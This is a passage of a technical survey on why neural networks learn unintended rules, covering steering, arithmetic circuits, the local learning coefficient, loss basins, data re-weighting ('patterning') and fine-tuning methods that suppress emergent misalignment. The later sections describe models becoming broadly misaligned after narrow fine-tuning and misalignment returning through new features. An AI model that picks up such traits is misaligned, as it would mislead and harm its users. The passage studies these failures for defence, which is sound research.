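These results explain why steering sometimes fails, which is useful for anyone who relies on it to test or correct a model. They may also help explain why Mini and colleagues' cheese vector worked only when the cheese was close to its original position. If a network does not represent position along a single direction, a vector that works for one position will not work for another.

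Wurgaft and colleagues do not explain why a model misgeneralises. They had to know the order of the days in advance to fit their curves, and in the language tasks the concept was always the answer itself. They name sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal as harder cases for future work, where nobody yet knows what shape to expect.

Curves could also make failures harder to find with autoencoders. Goodfire describes a language model that represents words with similar-sounding endings along a curve. An autoencoder split this curve into 23 features with descriptions such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'". Marks and colleagues read lists like this to look for irrelevant features, but a person who did the same here could easily miss that the 23 features belong together.

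### Errors that geometry helps to explain

A clear shape in a model's representations can suggest the wrong mechanism. Llama represents months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it computes the month six months after August by ordinary addition, rather than by moving halfway round the circle as the shape would suggest. It treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

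The team showed this by patching. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the question about August into a sum, it tended to answer 14. The addition happens in layer 18, but the circle for the answer does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

The model still uses geometry when it adds. It represents a number by its positions on several circles, which record the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers. For 14, the first three remainders are 0, 4 and 4. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that compute these positions for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. This is consistent with the remainder-detecting neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had found in arithmetic. However, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten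 times their natural size to change the model's answers by moving the positions. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete.

This mechanism explains why, when the interval was at most a year, most of Llama's mistakes on questions about months came when the answer passed the end of the year. It got 82% of these questions right overall. With addition, passing the end of the year requires an extra step, because month 14 has to be converted to month 2. If the model moved round a circle instead, passing December would be no different from passing any other month.

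To find where the failures arise, Feucht and colleagues took activations from questions about months that the model had answered wrongly and copied them into plain addition problems. The model then gave the correct sum in 63% of these interventions. Given "twenty months after October", for example, it had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June. The researchers found this explanation by tracing the computation, and looking only at the circle of months would have misled them.

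Geometry has a more direct role in Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, who examined how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. Many of its wrong digits are off by one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the way the model represents the carry, the amount that passes from one column to the next. A carry is a whole number, but the model's activations vary smoothly with a quantity that they call the carry potential:

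Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds it down. A small error does no harm when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.98, an error of 0.03 can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. Mistakes should therefore be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, and the model's error rates followed this pattern. In a picture of the final layer, the activations for wrong answers also tended to lie in the sparse zones between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

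The team could often recover the correct digit by reading the column sum and the carry potential from the activations and checking whether they agreed with the model's output. Once someone has worked out the rule behind this account, they can forecast which sums are risky from the digits alone, without reading the model's activations.

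## Using the loss landscape to tell solutions apart

Effective dimension and the other geometric markers describe a network's activations. Researchers can also study its loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the weights. Two networks can have about the same training loss but differ in how sensitive that loss is to changes in their weights. In one, even a small change may raise the loss, while in the other many weights can change without affecting it. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, relates this difference to which solution learning favours. If the theory holds for real training, it could help researchers explain why a network learns an unintended rule and predict whether more data would help.

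### Why many weights compute the same function

A simple example is a network with two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into abx. If the right answer is always x, the network is perfect whenever ab = 1, so (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) work equally well. The perfect settings form a curve, and moving the weights along it doesn't change the network's behaviour.

Large networks have much more of this freedom to change weights without changing the function. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. If a later layer doesn't use a neuron's output, the weights feeding that neuron can take any value, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

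Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters fits best and that the loss rises from it in every direction, like the sides of a bowl. Statisticians call models that break this assumption singular, and neural networks are among them. Counting a network's weights is therefore a poor way to measure its complexity.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how much freedom there is around one trained solution, w\*. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

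V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In some cases the volume also contains a power of log(1/ε), which matters less.

In the network abx, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the curve of perfect settings. The settings within the tolerance form a strip along the curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so the LLC is ½. If the data determined both weights separately, the settings within the tolerance would form a disc with a radius proportional to √ε and an area proportional to ε, so the LLC would be 1. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the LLC, and a direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing.

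The LLC can be lower still if the loss rises very slowly. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has an LLC of ¼ at the origin. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of 10,000 when the LLC is 1, 100 when it is ½ and only 10 when it is ¼.

Older measures of flatness use the curvature of the loss, which can differ between weight settings that compute the same function. In the network abx, the valley is about eight times as sharply curved at (4, ¼) as at (1, 1). The LLC is ½ at both points, and Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

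### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near w\* and record how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

Here n is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. With 100,000 examples, n / log n is about 8,686, so an average rise of 0.00576 gives an LLC of 50.

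The sampler starts at w\* and repeatedly takes a small step:

change in w = (s/2) × [γ(w\* − w) − (n / log n) × slope of the loss at w] + random noise

The number s sets the step size and the amount of noise. The slope, estimated on a small batch of examples, moves the weights towards lower loss, and the term with γ pulls them back towards w\*. If many directions are free, the noise can move the weights a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

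The result depends on these settings. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ should let the samples cover the whole basin around w\* but keep them out of neighbouring basins. Researchers can check their choices on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps, because mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC for these networks. Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers that adapt their steps to each weight do better on deep linear networks, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used these networks to narrow down its sampler settings.

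Ordinary networks have no known value for comparison, so Lau and colleagues rely on differences between similar networks rather than absolute values. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) still leaves open how best to tune the sampler. An alternative method, from *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), estimates the local volume itself. It needs fewer samples and also works far from a minimum.

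Even relative values of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different training settings. Most reached a training loss of zero, so the loss could not distinguish them. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLCs and to higher accuracy on ordinary test images.

### When the simpler solution wins

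Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of picking one. It starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−n × loss), which shrinks the share of probability held by settings that fit the data badly. A region's final share depends on how well its best settings fit the data and on how many good settings it contains.

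With n examples, a setting stays competitive only if its loss is within about 1/n of the best nearby. By the definition of the LLC, the volume of such settings is roughly (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. Adding the cost of the loss itself gives Watanabe's formula for the region around a solution:

−log(weight of the region) ≈ n × loss + λ log n

A region with a lower total has a larger share. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to two competing solutions, one simple but misaligned and the other complex but aligned. Subtracting one total from the other gives

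log(share of simple / share of complex) ≈ (λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n − n × (loss_simple − loss_complex)

Suppose the simple solution has an LLC of 50, the complex one has an LLC of 100, and the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001. This difference in loss could arise if the two solutions differ on one example in a thousand and the simple solution's loss on that example is higher by 1.

| Examples (n) | Advantage from simplicity, 50 log n | Penalty for higher loss, 0.001n | Balance |
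|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 | +451 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 100 | +476 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 | −309 |

The balance is in natural-log units, so +476 means the simple solution is e^476 times as probable. It remains more probable until n reaches about 671,000. Up to 50,000 examples, adding data increases its advantage.

If the unintended solution is the simpler one, a network trained on too few examples can be almost certain to learn it, even when the data favour the intended behaviour. More data of the same kind would eventually solve this problem. They would not help if both solutions fit the data equally well, as "go right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun, because the penalty is then zero and the advantage of the simpler solution keeps growing with n. The developer then has to change what the data contain, so that the unintended solution has a higher loss.

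The formula also suggests that simplicity matters more in fine-tuning, which may use only a few thousand examples. This is less certain, because fine-tuning starts from weights that pretraining has already shaped, and the formula is an approximation for large n. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which tends to give up some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

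All this assumes that the unintended solution has the lower LLC, which need not be true. The LLC measures how easily a particular network can implement a function, and this can differ from how simple the function is in the everyday sense. In reply to a critique by Skalse, Lau and colleagues constructed a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

output = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

Here f₁ copies its input, while f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the model's output differs from the table by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and the table has an LLC of 1/16. Near w = 1, the output differs from copying by an amount proportional to the distance from 1, so copying has the usual LLC of ½. Because its LLC is lower, the random table counts as the simpler solution for this model.

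Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived. They suspect that the weights of real networks act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. If so, the LLC might be closer to simplicity in the ordinary sense. But this is still a conjecture, so we can't assume that "go right" has a lower LLC than "get the coin" just because it is easier to describe.

In theory, a low LLC means lower expected error on new data in Bayesian learning. The expected error is about λ/n above the minimum, where λ is the LLC and n is the number of training examples, so an LLC of 50 and 100,000 examples give an excess of 0.0005. But this result applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. As Levine points out, the theory does not imply that the favoured solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that fails on data from other sources.

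### Whether gradient descent follows the same pattern

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and might never reach the region that the formula favours. We might expect some similarity between the two, because gradient descent on small batches is noisy and the LLC sampler is itself gradient descent with extra noise. But Levine describes the connection as a central open question. The definition of the LLC is also a problem, because it applies at a minimum, while a network can spend long stretches of training near saddle points, where the loss can still fall in some directions.

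Evidence from small networks is encouraging. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and others, who trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a simpler, general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then with further training moved to one that memorised the training problems and had a higher estimated LLC. The formula would give this order if more training steps had the same effect as more data.

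In grokking, or delayed generalisation, the LLC appears to change in the opposite direction. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Training accuracy was almost perfect from early on. The LLC, which they estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on held-back sums increased sharply.

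Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising basin with a high LLC to a generalising basin with a low one. This interpretation is compatible with Carroll's result. When two solutions fit the data almost equally well, the simpler one should be favoured, but if the complex one fits better, it should be favoured once there are enough data. The interpretation also agrees with the earlier explanation of grokking in terms of storage.

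The measured curves support this interpretation better than the mathematics does. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of each type of solution. For K hidden neurons, they are

memorising: at most pK/2

generalising: K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one, although the generalising solution is expected to have the lower LLC. The two values are not comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the freedom in the second. The claim that the LLC falls during grokking therefore depends on the sampler's estimates.

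The team also compared the LLC with the total curvature of the loss. The two rose and fell together during grokking, but afterwards the LLC kept falling while the curvature began to rise. So the LLC contains information that curvature lacks, although curvature alone would have been enough to track the transition.

The final LLC increased in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width learned to add. So networks that give the same answers can have very different LLCs, and nobody could tell from the LLC alone that a network had learned addition. These experiments also don't address the harder problem of distinguishing two rules that both pass an ordinary held-out test.

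Researchers have begun to extend the theory to agents. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) estimates the LLC using regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, instead of the loss. But the theory is still far from predicting a case like CoinRun, as Levine's list of open problems shows. One problem is to find how likely a two-layer network is to learn "move right" in a one-dimensional version of the game if the coin's position is random in a given share of training episodes. For linear policies, the input encoding determines the outcome, whatever the starting weights. For networks of finite width, the answer was still unknown in September 2026, even with only two hidden neurons.

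### Separate basins for separate strategies

A less ambitious approach is to look only at whether two networks lie in the same basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this for McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. For two copies with weights A and B, they measured the loss at regular steps along the straight line between them:

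w(α) = αA + (1 − α)B

The two copies share a basin if the loss stays low all along the line between them, and a barrier separates them if it rises. The team measured distance by the highest barrier on any part of the line.

A barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently. In the network abx, the settings (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) for (a, b) both correctly multiply the input by 1, but the point halfway between them, (2.125, 2.125), multiplies it by about 4.5. Juneja and colleagues therefore tried to match up corresponding neurons in different copies, to check whether the copies were just rearrangements of each other, and found no rearrangement that lowered the barrier. They then compared the basins with the copies' behaviour on unusual test sentences.

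They repeated the analysis for two other tasks, recognising duplicate questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In each task, the networks fell into a larger and a smaller cluster. The table gives average scores. The measure differs between tasks, but its maximum is always 1.

| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary test | 0.844 | 0.839 |
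| The same, misleading pairs made of the same words | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| The same, questions with rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammatical sentences, ordinary test | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| The same, sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The sentence-pair task gives the best evidence. All 12 copies in the smaller cluster did badly on the misleading pairs, although their ordinary accuracy was almost as high as the others'. In the duplicate-question task, the clusters differ more on the ordinary test than on the unusual one, relative to the spread within each cluster, so the basins may reflect general quality as much as strategy. The grammar task gives weak evidence because its smaller cluster is a single network out of 48, although that network generalised better than all the others.

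In the sentence-pair task, both basins correspond to shortcuts rather than the intended rule. Copies in the smaller basin ignore word order, while those in the larger one tend to accept any statement that forms a grammatical unit of the first sentence. Given "If the dog barked, the cat ran", a copy in the larger basin may conclude that the dog barked. Copies in the smaller basin did better on sentences that expose this grammatical shortcut, probably because they had not learned enough grammar to use it.

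A network's basin predicted its behaviour much better than sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a solution. Juneja and colleagues did not measure the LLC, because its estimator appeared only the following year. The basins can be identified from the training loss alone, so sorting the networks requires no unusual test sentences. But someone still has to test a few networks from each basin to find out which strategy they use.

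It may also be possible to predict a network's final strategy from its position within a basin well before training ends. During training on duplicate questions, networks near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in.

It is unclear how general the pattern is. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and it generalised better. Training the final layer on its own before fine-tuning the rest of BERT also removed most of the clustering. Research on image classifiers has mostly found that separate training runs end up in the same basin once their neurons are matched.

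The basins are separate only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them on which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, much as the curve ab = 1 joins (4, ¼) and (¼, 4). Networks along these paths did poorly on the misleading pairs. The low-loss region therefore contains many networks with bad strategies, and it is not obvious why training so often avoids them. The plain distance between two networks' weights also predicted their behaviour about as well as the barriers did, so the barriers may not be the most important factor.

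### A comparison in a billion-weight model

Researchers would like to find where a mechanism is forming in a large language model by measuring the geometry of each component. This could save a lot of work, because finding a circuit by intervention takes a separate search for every task. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested the idea in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 saved training checkpoints.

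The task was to predict the next closing bracket in nested strings with four types of bracket. Ji and colleagues first found a circuit of 26 components by intervention, without using geometry. Removing the directions that these components use to track open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks by changing the weights of one component at a time. The more a component matters for the task, the more tightly the task should constrain its weights.

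This was broadly true at the final checkpoint, where the ranking of components by estimated LLC correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of ablation. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the team had not identified the circuit for such text.

Ji and colleagues compared successive checkpoints to see whether geometry and causal effect also change at the same time. Changes in the overall curvature of the loss around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, but most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when they paired each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across all components, so the curvature contained little information about that particular component.

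A measure closer to the LLC counts the tightly constrained directions, and it was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. The count is therefore least useful for tracking the most important components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more influential by making the loss steeper along directions that were already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged.

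The model's sensitivity to a slight rescaling of a component's output gave the best match, with a correlation of 0.97. This agreement is not surprising, because slightly rescaling the output is close to a very small ablation.

The experiment also raises doubts about how to interpret LLC estimates for large models. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it had left the solution it was supposed to measure. When the team strengthened the pull towards the original weights enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior.

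Ji and colleagues therefore accepted only samples that left the predictions almost unchanged. Within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and the remaining correction was typically about 0.03%. Singular learning theory is most distinctive where curvature gives the wrong answer, and this experiment found hardly any such effect. The effect may be larger further from the trained weights, but models sampled there no longer make the same predictions.

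Curvature measurements also failed to reveal components that can replace one another. Removing all eight attention heads in the first layer does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the heads' combined curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in that sum, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight. A researcher who measured the curvature of one component at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of these heads, as would one who removed them one at a time.

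## Changing training so that a different structure forms

If a network's internal structure determines how it generalises, changing the structure that forms in training should change its behaviour on new inputs. Changing the structure is a stricter test than comparing finished networks, because researchers have to predict the result. Wang and Murfet tried this by altering the training data. Other teams leave the data unchanged and alter the model's activations during training.

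### How structure responds to data

Wang and Murfet call their method patterning. It relies on susceptibilities, which measure how much an internal property of a network responds to a small change in the training data. To estimate one, they sample many weight settings close to the trained network, as for the LLC. At each setting they record the property, φ, and how far the loss on one training example, ℓ, lies above the average loss, L. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

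χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together.

The formula works because giving an example more weight makes settings with a high loss on it less probable. Suppose three equally probable settings have φ values of 1, 2 and 3, and their losses on the example are 0.1 above average, average and 0.1 below average. The covariance is about −0.067, so χ is 0.067. Extra weight on the example would make the setting with the highest φ more probable, raising the average φ. The positive χ predicts this rise without any retraining.

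Some independent evidence suggests that susceptibilities reflect what a model has learned. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed them for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as variable names in mathematics. Half of the clusters matched a sparse-autoencoder feature from a larger model in the same family.

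The response matrix has a row for each internal property and a column for each training example. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the examples, the properties change by

dμ = χ dh

Patterning reverses this. The researcher chooses the desired change dμ and calculates

dh = χ† dμ

There are usually far more examples than properties, so many re-weightings would work, and the pseudo-inverse χ† picks the smallest. In this invented case, the aim is to lower property A by 1 and raise property B by 1:

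| Training example | Effect on A | Effect on B | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A changes by 2 × (−0.2) + (−1) × 0.6 = −1, and B by 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.6 = +1. Each weight changes in proportion to the example's effect on B minus its effect on A. This rule is exact here because the two columns of effects are orthogonal and equally large, but it isn't always exact. Re-weighting can't change a property that no example affects.

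### Growing and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit, which transformers use to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again. An attention head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector. At the second "the", a head in a later layer uses these records to attend to "cat", the token that followed "the" last time, and makes "cat" more likely as the next word.

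Wang and Murfet used a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The response matrix can be split into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern of responses across the heads. Earlier research had found that the second-strongest pair links repeated sequences to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet could therefore target the circuit by changing the loss weight of tokens that strongly show this data pattern. They multiplied these loss weights by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

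With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than normal and matched repeated sequences more strongly. The unaltered models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

Unsurprisingly, a model trained without repeated sequences fails to develop a circuit for continuing them. Wang and Murfet report no comparison with picking out repeated sequences by hand, which would have taken much less computation, since computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model. Suppressing the circuit also changed the model's responses to numbers and parts of words somewhat, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted. The experiment shows that data can control a known structure by degrees, but not that this changes which of two rules a model follows on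 unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing between the two bracket rules

In the bracket task, a network can learn Nested, which requires the brackets to match properly, or Equal-Count, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so Watanabe's formula favours whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore used a response matrix with two rows, one for a Nested solution and one for an Equal-Count solution. Each row records how each training string affects that solution's LLC.

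They measured 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly matched except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like `()))`. More of these should raise the LLC of Nested.
- "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by two and a depth that is mostly below zero, like `))()`. More of these should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

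Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives a network no direct evidence for either rule. This makes the test much stronger than placing a few coins at random in CoinRun, where the new levels reward only one rule.

Wang and Murfet made two new datasets by replacing some of the strings labelled False. In one, almost-nested strings replaced over a third of them, and in the other, almost-equal strings replaced about two thirds. They trained 100 networks on each new dataset and 100 on the original. They also measured the LLCs of 15 of the existing networks on the new datasets. As before, an out-of-distribution accuracy of 1 means perfect agreement with Nested, and 0 means perfect agreement with Equal-Count.

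| Training data | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. With more almost-equal strings, more networks learned Nested because these strings made Nested simpler. Wang and Murfet had expected the strings to have this effect by making Equal-Count more complex.

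The difference between the two LLCs still shifted in Nested's favour, and so did the networks' behaviour. The result therefore supports the link between relative LLC and the rule a network learns, but it is evidence against relying on susceptibilities to predict how a large change in the data will affect each solution. With only two datasets, predictions that accuracy will rise or fall could also be right by luck, though a drop from 0.310 to 0.004 is hard to dismiss.

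Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have failed, because it holds only for very small changes and the experiment replaced two thirds of the False strings. Their choice of strings could also have contributed. Some of the strings with the most extreme susceptibilities were labelled True and had no pattern that the researchers could easily describe, so they instead described False strings that were nearly as extreme and generated thousands of new strings to fit that description. The experiment therefore tested the researchers' interpretation of the calculation as well as the calculation itself.

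The team also judged the retrained networks by their answers. They did not report whether the networks that rejected the test strings had developed the attention heads that track violations. The evidence connects data to LLC and LLC to behaviour, but does not show which components changed.

### A reward model that prefers long answers

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, because the answers people preferred in the training data are somewhat more often the longer ones.

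The benchmark RM-Bench can reveal this bias. The longer or more formatted answer is correct in its easy comparisons and wrong in its hard ones. The team estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then re-weighted the pairs to lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones, and retrained the model.

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall score hardly changed, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging answers in general. On another benchmark, which the team had consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Re-weighting the pairs by length alone worked far worse. The weights also improved accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points in a smaller model from the same family and 13.6 points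 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

The one serious side effect was a 44.1-point fall in accuracy on easy comparisons in the part of the benchmark that checks whether a model wrongly favours refusing acceptable requests. The team traced most of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the team set these weights back to 1, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on hard comparisons remained. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, people can read the pairs that seem to be behind a side effect and test whether they caused it.

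This is good evidence that patterning can be useful at scale, but weaker evidence about internal structure, because the rows of the matrix were losses on benchmark questions rather than properties of heads or solutions. The changes were again large, and 5.3% of the pairs received negative weights. For those pairs, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They say that the theory gives a direction for the change, and that the change's success at this strength is an empirical finding.

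### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

Two methods from 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) by Casademunt and colleagues and preventative steering by Chen and colleagues, change a model's activations instead of its training data. Both aim to let the model learn a task from flawed examples without picking up an unwanted trait, but they work in opposite ways.

CAFT removes the trait by first finding directions that represent the unwanted concept, then ablating them throughout fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ablation applies both when the model computes its answer and when training computes how to change the weights. Training therefore can't reduce the loss by using those directions.

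Preventative steering adds a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as being evil, to a model's activations during fine-tuning. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the procedure. A model answers the same questions once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful, and a second model checks that the answers differ as intended. The persona vector is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones. The researcher adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer, trains only a low-rank adapter, and removes the vector after training.

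Adding a trait's persona vector during training can prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose bad examples would normally push an activation four units along the vector. If the researcher has already added those four units, the model can fit the examples without learning much of the shift itself. Removing the vector after training then removes the trait too. This is a simplification, because a fixed vector can't match everything the examples would teach.

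Riché and colleagues compared the methods on nine tasks, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one task, the model trained on dangerous extreme-sports advice in French and was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Methods that suppressed more of the unwanted trait generally taught less of the wanted one. On average, preventative steering balanced the two better than CAFT, though results varied greatly between tasks. Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the persona vector with an adapter trained on the unwanted trait. Its average results were better still, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell by how much.

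Other tests of CAFT have had mixed results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried to use it to remove the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model. The biases shrank modestly but remained substantial in all the models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) credits CAFT with a better trade-off than stopping training early, but notes that it needs separate interpretability work for each model. Early stopping takes little effort and is a strong alternative, since on average models had learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared.

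Removing a concept can also harm performance if the task depends on that concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked two kinds of concept while fine-tuning a model on clinical data. Blocking concepts related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse.

### When training finds another route

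Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, took a softer approach. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that made a normal Llama model with 8 billion weights misaligned when strengthened or weakened, and repaired a misaligned version when they reversed the change. They selected 20 of these and added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty is

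λ × max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained, z_base its activation in the original model, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. For features that misalignment weakens, the sign is reversed.

The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but blocking them also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% of its original value. This was a better trade-off than preventative steering gave. Penalising random features did not have the same effect.

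In these experiments, the model had to learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming harmful elsewhere. Riché and colleagues object to such tests because a method that limits all generalisation will look successful, even if it would also stop useful lessons from generalising. The result with random features makes it less likely that the penalty worked only by restraining the model in general, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether a wanted trait could still spread.

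Training for more epochs gradually brought misalignment back, even with a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the blocked layer did not prevent this. Copying the original model's activations into the blocked layer while the misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present in that layer. A new search found other features there that could produce misalignment, and blocking these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower.

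This result supports the link between structure and behaviour, because preventing one set of features from growing changed how the model generalised, as expected. With enough training, however, a different set of features produced much the same behaviour, so knowing one structure that causes a failure is not enough to rule the failure out.

### Where to intervene

Changing the data requires an estimate of how each example affects the competing solutions. To make this estimate, Wang and Murfet used networks that already followed each bracket rule, and the reward-model team used a benchmark that separated style from correctness. The method also requires access to the training process and a lot of computing power. Computing the susceptibilities for the reward model took about 2,000 hours on B200 data-centre chips, and each target then required a full retraining. The method can fail because the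 linear prediction is wrong, or because examples that teach the shortcut, such as the pairs with short refusals, also teach something useful.

CAFT and preventative steering let the developer keep flawed data, but the developer needs to know before fine-tuning how the particular model represents the unwanted trait. If the set of directions is incomplete, the model can still learn the trait in other ways, and too broad a set may remove something the task needs.

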